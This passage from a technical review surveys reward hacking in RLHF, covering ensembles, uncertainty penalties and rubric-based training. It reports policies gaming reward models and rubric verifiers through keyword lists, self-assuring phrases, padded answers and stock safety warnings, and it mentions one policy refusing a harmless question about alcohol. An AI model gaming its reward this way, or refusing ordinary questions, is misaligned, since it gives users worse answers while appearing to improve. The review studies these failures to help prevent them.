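independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, five models count as 1.7, and no number of models will ever count as more than 2. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among the errors of nine language models that were judging the same items. The formula puts their worth at 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

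Afrin and Shihab tested their analysis on 320 grade-school maths problems, each with 32 attempted solutions from a small language model. They tried every possible ensemble of five reward models and six ways of combining the scores, then measured the results on 120 of the problems.

| Selection rule | Problems with a correct solution selected |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 7.5% |
| Mean of five | 10.0% |
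| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |

A perfect selector would have reached about 37%. No rule for combining the models' scores was reliably better than the mean. Using five models instead of one raised the rate by 2.8 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8) and made the winning scores less inflated. The model that wrote the solutions got only 3% of them right, so the test is weak evidence about stronger systems.

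To detect a shared error, a developer needs a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. Exact answers work well for maths. For open-ended questions, developers usually substitute a stronger language model, but that model's random errors look exactly like errors shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges can solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. When they compared two judges from different model families, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. When judges disagree this much, it is hard to say which one, if either, measures the true reward.

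### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before training and left open whether ensembles would help when developers keep gathering new ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of feedback with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model compared the answers, and a new reward model learned from the comparisons.

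Averaging the reward models from all the rounds worked no better than using the latest one alone. Training one reward model on the pooled comparisons from every round worked best. With reward models of 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, the mean and the minimum came close to that result by the fourth round. A little overoptimization remained with every method Wolf and colleagues used. Pooling probably helps because new comparisons cover the kind of strange answer a policy learns to write, like the keyword list about wine stains.

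Ensembles also take more computation to run. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that four reward models took about four times as long as one to score a batch of answers, using TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Their alternative method copies parts of one language model into several "experts", trains them together as a reward model, and merges them back into a single model that runs at the ordinary speed.

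All the reward models were trained on human comparisons. Fu and Xue then trained a policy on each kind of reward, and GPT-4.1 nano compared the policies' answers. The figures below are for the best version of their merged model.

| Ensemble rule | Merged model won | Tied | Ensemble won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Mean − λ × variance | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

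The mean was the hardest rule for the merged model to beat, and it beat a weaker version of that model by 17.1% to 11.8%. The minimum did worst. This matches the pattern in *Helping or Herding?*, where the cautious rules had a clear advantage when labels were flipped at random but lost it when the labels came from people. The merged model was also subject to reward hacking, since its gold score declined after its peak.

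Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used judges from different companies. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school maths problems without showing it the answers. For each solution, they asked a language model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. When the policy acted as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with the correct answers. With further training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

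Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges: the policy itself, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. Averaging log probabilities is a fairly cautious rule. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average is −1.16, lower than the −0.69 that results if all four give it 50%. A solution therefore needed a high probability from nearly all the judges to score well. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found forms of reasoning that most of the judges accepted even when the solution was wrong.

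These models are small by current standards, and they answered a written question instead of predicting human choices. The result is still the most direct recent evidence on shared errors, because the judges came from four developers and a program could check whether they were right.

Information from outside the ensemble did help. Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single judge and included the correct answers to some of the problems in its instructions. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training when they included 10% of the answers, and declined only slightly when they included 1%.

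### Random flips and a misread phrase

Suppose a company tells its annotators to prefer "well supported" answers, meaning answers whose evidence backs up their claims. In each of 10,000 comparisons, one answer gives sound reasons without references, and the other lists impressive but irrelevant references.

In one version of this invented case, all the annotators understand the phrase, but a quarter of the labels flip at random. The sound answers win 7,500 comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula scores them 1.1 points higher. The flips shrink the gap but don't change which answers rank first. Any further errors from the random seed will differ between reward models, so an ensemble can average them out or penalise them.

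In the other version, no labels flip, but three-quarters of the annotators take "well supported" to mean "has references". The votes again split 75 to 25, but now the answers with irrelevant references win 7,500 comparisons and score 1.1 points higher. Five reward models trained on these labels could agree as closely as five trained on the flipped ones, but they would agree on the wrong ranking, and the policy would learn to add references. A larger ensemble or more labels from the same annotators would estimate that wrong ranking more precisely.

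An ensemble therefore works better against random label flips than against errors from annotators misreading a phrase in the same way. If every annotator misread the phrase, the data would not contain even a minority of labels based on the correct reading.

A phrase with two common readings falls in between, closer to the unfavourable case. With enough data, every reward model trained on the pooled votes learns the same compromise between the readings. All five would then give the keyword list about wine stains 9.5, unless differences in pretraining led some to score such an unusual answer lower. A single model that estimates its own uncertainty takes less computation to run, but it learns from the same labels.

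A misreading would show up as disagreement among an ensemble's members only if they learned from people who had answered differently worded questions. In each of these experiments, the members learned from labels collected under the same instructions, took their labels from the same gold model, or answered the same question.

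## Lowering the reward where the reward model is uncertain

A single reward model can estimate its own uncertainty, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues and Siththaranjan and colleagues. Other researchers have included the uncertainty in the reward, usually by subtracting a penalty for it.

### A reward with a mean and a spread

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, gave an ordinary reward model a second output. The first output is the mean reward for an answer, μ, and the second sets the standard deviation, σ. When the model compares answers A and B, the gap z between their rewards follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A − μ_B and standard deviation √(σ_A² + σ_B²). The chance that people prefer A is the Bradley-Terry formula averaged over that distribution:

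P(A preferred to B) = average of logistic(z)

The model learns the spread from ordinary comparisons, without separate labels, because a wider spread moves its predictions closer to 50%. If A's mean is 2 points higher than B's and there is almost no spread, the model predicts that 88% of people will choose A. If the gap has a standard deviation of 3, it predicts 72%. Training narrows the spread when a rater chooses A and widens it when a rater chooses B, because the wider spread gave B a 28% chance instead of 12%.

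The votes on one pair aren't enough to determine the spread, much as Fang and colleagues warned, so the model has to rely on what it learns from other pairs.

To turn the spread into a penalty, Sun and colleagues measure how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of other answers. They reason that a standard deviation of 10 matters a great deal if mean rewards differ by 1 and hardly at all if they differ by 10,000. The overlap of two normal distributions is

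√(2σ_A σ_B / (σ_A² + σ_B²)) × e^(−(μ_A − μ_B)² / (4(σ_A² + σ_B²)))

It is 1 for identical distributions. For two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 4 points apart, it is 0.14. The policy then trains on

reward = μ − λu

where u is the answer's average overlap with up to 10,000 recent answers.

Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy for about 3,500 steps. They trained the proxy reward models on half of their human comparisons, and used the other half to train a separate reward model as a substitute for the true reward. With an ordinary reward model, the true reward began to fall at around step 1,500. An ensemble of five reward models delayed the fall slightly. The new method delayed it until around step 3,000 and reached a higher peak. By the end, the policy trained on the ordinary reward refused to say how much alcohol a person can drink per day, while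 the policy trained with the penalty answered.

The penalty delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. With the penalty's strength λ set to 0, the method did only slightly better than an ordinary reward model, and with λ = 100 the policy never learned a stable way of answering. The model standing in for the true reward was trained on the same kinds of comparison as the proxies, so it probably missed any bias shared by all the labels.

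The overlap measure can also penalize the worst answer least, as the wine-stain example shows. The proxy gave 6 to the sentence, 6 to the guide and 9.5 to the keyword list. If all three have a standard deviation of 1, the average overlap is 0.61 for the sentence and the guide but only 0.22 for the list, because nothing else scores near it. Even if the list's standard deviation alone rose to 4, its overlap would be 0.57, against 0.79 for the other two. The penalty on the list would grow once the policy wrote many such lists, since they would overlap with one another. Some of the benefit in long training runs may therefore come from discouraging repetition.

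### Deriving a pessimistic reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty from a general principle. Suppose the reward model gives an answer a distribution p over possible rewards. An imaginary opponent may replace p with another distribution, Q, to make the answer look worse, but pays for moving away from p:

pessimistic reward = minimum over Q of [average reward under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p)]

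This is the KL penalty again, applied to beliefs about the reward instead of to the policy. The opponent does best by giving extra weight to low rewards:

Q(r) = p(r) × e^(−r/β) / C, where C = E[e^(−r/β)]

E stands for the average under p. Taking logarithms gives log(Q/p) = −r/β − log C. The divergence is the average of this under Q, so β × KL(Q ‖ p) equals −(average reward under Q) − β log C. The two average rewards cancel, which leaves

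pessimistic reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average inside the logarithm is e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula becomes

pessimistic reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance rule for ensembles, with λ = 1/(2β). When β is very large, e^(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, so the pessimistic reward approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, the lowest possible reward dominates the average, so the pessimistic reward approaches the minimum. The three ways of combining an ensemble's scores correspond to different values of β.

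The table applies both formulas to five scores for one answer: 9, 4, 4, 4 and 1. Their mean is 4.4.

| β | Exact formula | Formula for a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.09 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 2.47 | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 1.40 | −8.88 |

At β = 0.25, the normal formula gives a reward far below 1, which is the lowest score that any of the five models gave. Hahami and colleagues point out this fault using a hypothetical ensemble in which eight models approve of an answer and two do not. They still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula. But the normal formula uses the variance of the scores, and an estimate of that variance from five models is typically off by about 71%.

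They set β equal to τ, the weight of the penalty for moving the policy, so that a developer has one less setting to tune. At the τ of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used with their ensembles, the variance would have a weight of 50. Hahami and colleagues allow a developer to choose a different β for the reward, but the developer then has to tune it.

Accounting for uncertainty can raise the reward instead of lowering it. Hahami and colleagues averaged over the uncertain reward in a standard Bayesian way, with no opponent, and got β log E[e^(r/β)]. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ + σ²/(2β), so of two answers with the same mean, the more uncertain one gets a higher reward. The argument for subtracting an uncertainty penalty is that training searches for high scores, and the highest scores tend to be overestimates.

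Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, but Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) provide some evidence for weighing variance in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Their method penalizes the policy more for moving towards answers whose scores have high variance. In a simulation with three possible answers, it cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. In tests with small language models, the policies' rewards also varied less between training runs. The theory behind the method assumes that each reward estimate is correct on average, and a shared misreading of the instructions breaks that assumption.

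### Separating annotators' disagreement from missing data

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* divides the expected reward instead of subtracting from it:

score = μ / (1 + λ(a × σ_m + b × σ_h))

Here σ_m is the spread among five estimates of future reward, a sign of missing data, and σ_h is the spread among three simulated annotators. With the settings in the experiments (λ = 2, a = b = 0.5), the formula reduces to μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h). An action with an estimated value of 4 gets a score of 2 if the two spreads add up to 1.

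In the main test, an agent moved around a small grid. The goal was worth 10 points. A trap gave 4 points under the proxy reward but counted against the agent under the true reward, and the agent could return to it repeatedly.

| | Ordinary agent | Agent with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Trap visits per episode | 16.2 | 0 ± 1 |
| Proxy reward per episode | 57.8 | 9.1 |
| True reward per episode | −19.8 | −4.0 |

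The paper reports a 93.7% reduction in trap visits. The agent lost 84% of its proxy reward, much of which had come from the trap. Its true reward improved but stayed below zero, even though reaching the goal was worth 10, so the agent still did the task poorly despite visiting the trap far less often.

Discounting the reward for either kind of uncertainty reduced trap visits. There were 13.5 visits when both kinds were measured but not used for discounting, 9 when the discount used only the annotators' spread, and 4 when it used only the spread among the five estimates. When 10%, 20% and 30% noise was added to the annotators' feedback, trap visits stayed near zero with discounting and rose steadily without it.

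Another test used two simulated bodies that learn to hop or walk. In the walking task, ordinary agents earned a reward of about 350 by exploiting quirks of the simulated physics. The agent with discounting stayed near 110, about the same as a separate agent trained to walk steadily.

These experiments all used grid worlds and simulated walkers, and no person gave any feedback. The simulation also made the traps easy to spot. One annotator's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so disagreement was highest where the proxy was wrong. The method assumes that errors in the reward grow with uncertainty, and the experiment built that assumption in. If all three annotators had given the trap the same high rating, σ_h would have been zero there.

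Dividing also works badly for negative values. An action expected to lose 4 points scores −4 with no uncertainty and −2 if the spreads add up to 1, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better.

### Rounding scores into groups

Reward models can also err by scoring equally good answers differently. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the reward model Skywork V1 on a question asking for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both won titles. It gave Jack Sock, who did not, a slightly higher score than Farah, −18.8. A policy can raise its reward by exploiting these differences without giving better answers.

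Their remedy sorts the answers to a prompt into groups and gives every answer in a group the same whole-number reward. The program scores each answer four times, switching off a random 2% of the network's units each time, and uses the variation among the four scores to estimate σ. It then computes the chance that the true gap between two answers' scores is smaller than a tolerance, Δ. Two answers can share a group only if that chance exceeds a threshold.

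For Skywork V1, Δ was 10 and the threshold was 80%. If two answers score 4 points apart and each score has a standard deviation of 3, the chance is 92%, so they can share a group. If they score 8 points apart, the chance falls to 68%, which is too low.

Under this formula, more uncertainty makes two answers less likely to share a group. If their scores are 4 points apart and each has a standard deviation of 10, the chance drops to 50%. The tolerance therefore causes the rounding, and the uncertainty estimate only limits it. This may be why Viswanathan and colleagues were surprised to find that estimating the variation from more runs did not improve performance.

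One test of the method against a known flaw used a reward model trained on two kinds of comparison. In 80%, the preferred answer followed the instructions and the other did not. In the other 20%, the two answers were equally correct and the preferred one used more hedging words, such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores learned to hedge heavily and then became worse at following instructions. When asked a riddle, it answered "a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino". A policy trained on the grouped scores hedged less and kept most of its accuracy.

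They also trained policies with four public reward models and tested them on maths and on following instructions. Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and never made it significantly worse. With the reward model GRM and a low KL penalty, for example, the score on the MATH test was 39.5 with raw scores and 45.9 with grouped ones. The starting policy scored 47.2, so in this case grouping mostly prevented damage. With Skywork V2 and a higher KL penalty, the average MATH score fell from 51.6 to 33.4 with grouping, but results varied so much across the three runs that the difference was not significant.

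Grouping also removes real differences in quality. On a test with several correct answers per question, grouping raised the share of equally good answers that GRM treated as equal from 41% to 79%, but lowered the share of good answers that GRM ranked above bad ones from 97% to 83%. For the wine-stain answers, a tolerance well above 3.5 points would put the keyword list in the same group as the sentence and the guide, so the reward would neither encourage nor discourage writing the list.

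### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A developer can also use uncertainty to decide when to call a more accurate judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast reward model with a language model that reasons before it judges. On the hard part of RM-Bench, one version of Skywork-Reward was right 46.6% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the language model DeepSeek-R1. But the language model takes many times longer, so using it for every comparison would slow training too much.

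Their reward model compares two answers directly and estimates how far the pair lies from its training data. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the program sends the pair to the judge to pick the better answer or call a tie. Otherwise it uses the reward model's comparison. For each answer to a prompt, the program averages the estimated gaps between that answer and the others, and the policy trains on that average.

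Xu and colleagues compare pairs because single scores have no fixed zero point, so the spread of an ensemble's scores can make it look uncertain even when its members agree on every ranking. The ten scores in the Superman example alone don't show whether the models would have ranked any two answers differently.

The method sends a stronger judge only the pairs that are unlike the training data. The reward model still scores the pairs on which people simply disagree, because a stronger judge may know more about an unfamiliar topic but can't settle a difference in taste. The reward model was wrong more often on pairs with high uncertainty. For the same number of calls to the judge, sending uncertain pairs gave better accuracy and better policies than sending random ones.

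The method depends on the reward model identifying the cases it can't judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same point about AI judges that ask for guidance, and warns that general-purpose language models are unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty.

### Whether caution can backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that cautious training can make later reward hacking worse. They first trained a language model with direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to people's comparisons without a separate reward model. A higher value of the setting β makes this training more cautious by keeping the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each policy further on the average score of three reward models, and used accuracy on grade-school maths problems as the true reward. Their measure of hacking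 damage rose with β, from 31.1 at β = 0.31 to 43.0 at 1.0 and 145.8 at 2.38.

They propose that lowering the reward where the reward models are uncertain narrows the range of answers a policy gives. The reward models had few training examples like the remaining answers and disagree about them, and further training exploits the models' errors.

Their own data support only the last step of this explanation: disagreement between the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09. The variety of the policies' word choices, measured as entropy, was almost the same at all three settings (0.81 to 0.82), and the most cautious policy's answers were closer to the reward models' training data, not further from it. The theory also contradicts the explanation. A higher β keeps a policy closer to its starting point, which should preserve variety, and the proof in their appendix shows entropy rising with β.

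The damage figures are also hard to interpret. Sahoo and colleagues divide the proxy reward and the true reward by their starting values, subtract one from the other, and add up the differences only for periods when the proxy is ahead. The proxy was behind for most of training, so the figures leave most of it out. At the lowest β, the difference swung to about −3 million, probably because dividing by a starting accuracy of zero produced an extreme value. The later training used a KL penalty that also depended on β, so the policies differed in more than their starting points. Three results would also fall in increasing order by chance one time in six.

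The experiment doesn't test a pessimistic reward, because the cautious training came before the reward models were used, and the later training used their average score with no deduction for disagreement. If disagreement does rise after cautious training, such a deduction would be larger. The result is a reason to measure hacking after cautious training instead of assuming that cautious training prevents it.

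### Certain and wrong

All these methods need the reward model to be uncertain where it is wrong, but an ambiguous phrase can leave it certain. When the company asked for "well supported" answers, three-quarters of the annotators thought this meant "has references". After 10,000 comparisons, the reward model scores answers with irrelevant references 1.1 points higher. By then, the uncertainty from limited data gives this gap a standard deviation of only about 0.02.

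If the sound answers have a fixed reward of 0 and β = 0.25, the formula μ − σ²/(2β) deducts about 0.001 points from the answers with irrelevant references. With only 100 comparisons, it would have deducted about 0.11. Collecting more data has almost removed the penalty without reducing the error.

A spread that reflects disagreement would be wider, because a quarter of the annotators voted the other way. But its width can't show which side understood the phrase. Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the labels in their training data and measured the reward model's uncertainty. The uncertainty rose as the share approached one half, then fell as the reversed labels became the majority and the model grew more certain of the wrong preference.

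Sending uncertain cases to a judge would not help much either. Answers with long lists of references are common in the company's training data, so the reward model would treat them as familiar and score them itself. If the judge did see them, it would have to interpret "well supported" too.

A reward model can also be certain and wrong about outputs that hardly ever appear. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyses a policy that rarely gives bad outputs and a reward model that overrates them. Suppose 1% of outputs are bad, and the reward model scores them 1 instead of −1 but correctly scores the rest 0. Its average squared error is only 0.04, so it looks accurate. But training with τ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^10, or about 22,000, and over 99% of outputs become bad.

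They therefore ask experts to label outputs that training could lead to, rather than those the judge is unsure about. Their method samples from a policy already trained against the judge and gives extra weight to its rarer outputs. They tested it on writing clinical notes and on a sycophancy task. Reward hacking persisted when they corrected the judge with labels for the original policy's outputs, but decreased when they used labels for the new sample. The method assumes that the judge is roughly right to begin with, which a developer usually can't check, and that the experts know what was meant. An expert who took "well supported" to mean "has references" would confirm the judge's mistake.

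## Rubrics that a model satisfies while its answers get worse

A company that wants "well supported" answers could define the phrase in a rubric, with criteria such as whether the answer names a study and reports its result correctly. A language model called the verifier decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns these decisions into a reward. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, name Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers use rubric-like criteria in training or in preparing data. They also warn that criteria written in ordinary language remain ambiguous and underspecified, so the model being trained can meet a criterion as worded without doing what it was intended to require.

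*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can satisfy a rubric while its answers get worse. The verifier may credit an answer with something it doesn't contain, or the verifier may apply every criterion correctly but the rubric leaves out part of what makes an answer good.

### From a checklist to a reward

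Each question has its own rubric, and each criterion has a weight. The reward is

reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided) / sum of all weights

where a negative weight, which marks an undesired criterion, counts by its size. In an invented example, a user with a cold asks whether to take some leftover antibiotics.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not work against colds and that needless use breeds resistant bacteria | 5 |
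| Advises seeing a doctor if breathing becomes difficult | 3 |
| Uses plain language | 1 |
| Contains no medical errors | 1 |

An answer scores (5 + 1 + 1)/10 = 0.7 if it does everything except mention breathing. Rewriting the last line as "Contains a medical error", with a weight of −1, would give the same result. The rubrics in this study had only positive weights.

Mahmoud and colleagues used 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, with rubrics from RubricHub, a collection that language models generated. For each question the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 16 answers, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. They trained it four times, on each subject once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Developers have a reason to pick a cheap verifier, since five passes through the medical questions take about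 a million grading calls, by the count in Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*.

A reference panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics as the verifiers, but its verdicts were not used in the reward. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit on 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

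The panel stands in for human experts, and Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. That is roughly as well as human graders match one another on similar tasks. GPT-OSS-120B scored as well as the panel, and GPT-4o-mini was only four to six points behind. The panel members agree with one another far more than they agree with the experts, so they may share some errors. The expert check used different questions and rubrics, and answers from older models.

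### Credit that the panel refused

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer 300 test questions. They picked out the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check, and computed

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

A credit that even one panel member accepts does not count as exploitation, which makes the measure conservative.

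| Verifier used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some false credits would appear even if the policy learned nothing, because it writes a new answer at each check and the verifier makes scattered mistakes. Real improvements also run out as training continues, which by itself raises the share of credits that are false. But the scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising after the panel's levelled off, so false credits were accumulating. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

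The pattern was the same on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Under the weak verifier, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. Under the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve in *Rubric Dropout*, using a newer policy, Qwen3-8B, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. On the hard part of HealthBench, the score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave the same kind of answers climbed to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Dropping random criteria from the reward at each step made these declines smaller. Written criteria can thus lead to the same overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured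 with learned reward models.

### Three misreadings of "states A and B"

To find out what the verifiers were getting wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each false credit in one sentence, without mentioning the subject matter. They grouped the descriptions into three types, then sorted all 53,447 false credits from the four training runs into these types. The answers in the table are invented, and each wrongly earns the 5 points for the antibiotics criterion.

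| Misreading | Share | Answer that gets full credit | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | "Antibiotics don't work against colds." | Resistance is missing |
| Content implied but not stated | 34.6% | "Rest, drink plenty, and keep antibiotics for when a doctor prescribes them." | The reader has to guess both facts |
| Right topic, wrong claim | 29.4% | "Antibiotics work slowly on colds, and your body gets used to them." | Both claims are false |

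In most "part of a compound" errors, the answer left out half of the compound; these cases made up 32.9% of all false credits. In the rest, the answer listed too few items. Errors about implied content were split almost evenly between claims the answer never made and claims that lacked a required reason or qualifier. When the claim was wrong, the verifier had usually checked only the general topic, though sometimes it had accepted a related concept instead of the right one.

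The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind of error was nearly identical for both and barely changed during training.

Ambiguous criteria can't explain all of the false credits. The grading instructions required every verifier to give credit only if an answer met all parts of a criterion, and a third of the false credits broke that rule. But the instructions made an exception for lists introduced by words such as "including", where one example was enough. If the author of a criterion meant the whole list, a verifier following the instructions would still give full credit to an answer with a single item.

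When a half-answer scores the same as a full one, the policy earns no extra reward for writing the other half. Game agents rewarded for partly following an instruction got stuck in a similar way.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether credit depends on the required content. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for check-ups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit anyway. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever satisfied the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the answers it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic remarks instead, the figures were 93.1%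 and 95.0%, so the required content made a surprisingly small difference.

These studies infer exploitation from disagreement between models. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead created the flaw themselves by adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature to an ordinary judge's score. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On an instruction-following task, it was exploiting a bonus for certain words by step 116, but it took until step 478 to exploit a bonus for praising its own answer. Self-praise probably took longer because, early in training, it appeared more often in answers that failed the task.

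### A higher score for a worse answer

Even a perfect verifier would not fix the gaps in the rubric. Suppose a long answer about antibiotics satisfies the first three criteria but contains a medical error. It scores 0.9, while a short, correct answer that leaves out the advice about breathing scores 0.7.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical run with the strong verifier. The three panel models compared answers from the trained policy and the original on 500 questions, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

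| Quality | Original policy | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 |

All three models gave the trained policy a lower overall rating. The pattern also held in the other training runs, but with the strong verifier, overall quality fell about half as much in medicine, and by 0.31 points instead of 1.65 in science. Even in that science run, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting point when the judge didn't see the rubric.

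The judges who worked without a rubric still had instructions that favoured short answers. Conciseness was one of the five qualities they rated. They also had to count false claims and mark a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. An answer with five or more false claims got the lowest mark for correctness, however many true ones it contained. As the policy satisfied more of the criteria about what to include, its answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false stayed about the same. Part of the fall in correctness therefore reflects the length of the answers more than carelessness, although a patient who reads the whole answer still reads more false claims.

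Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting, so their results can't show how much chance variation in training affected the outcome. Two later studies help with that. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy on the same collection of rubrics with a different verifier. GPT-5.4, given the same instructions for judging without a rubric, preferred the trained policy's answers to the original's in only 3.1% of medical comparisons and 38.6% of science ones. The average medical answer grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters.

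*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the training with three random seeds on Qwen3-4B. A language model graded appropriateness using criteria that physicians had written and that were not used in training. The score on ordinary rubric criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care.

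Two judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model in medicine, in 65.7% and 93.6% of comparisons. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of comparisons and the other in 1.2%. In creative and other writing tasks, both almost always preferred the trained model. So rubric training doesn't always make answers worse, and in some subjects the result depends heavily on the judge.

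### What the rubrics paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the balance of the criteria was the problem. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should include. About half of all the weight was on specific statements, and the rest of the 90.2% was on lists of items, mentions of topics, safety warnings and style. Only 8.6% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it can mislead.

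During training, the share of "include" criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety warnings, from 25.6% to 60.4%, which a policy can achieve by adding stock phrases. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given question, answers that satisfied more "include" criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), but there was no such link for "avoid" criteria.

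Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. They also point to HealthBench, where "avoid" criteria carry 22.5% of the weight and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. But the better balance can't explain the smaller fall, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges who gave the ratings didn't see them.

Ryu and colleagues tested the suspected cause by having a language model raise the weights of the "avoid" criteria. The trained policy's win rate against the original rose only from 3.1% to 8.5%, and on HealthBench questions it fell from 7.1% to 6.3%. Changing the weights did not help in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* either.

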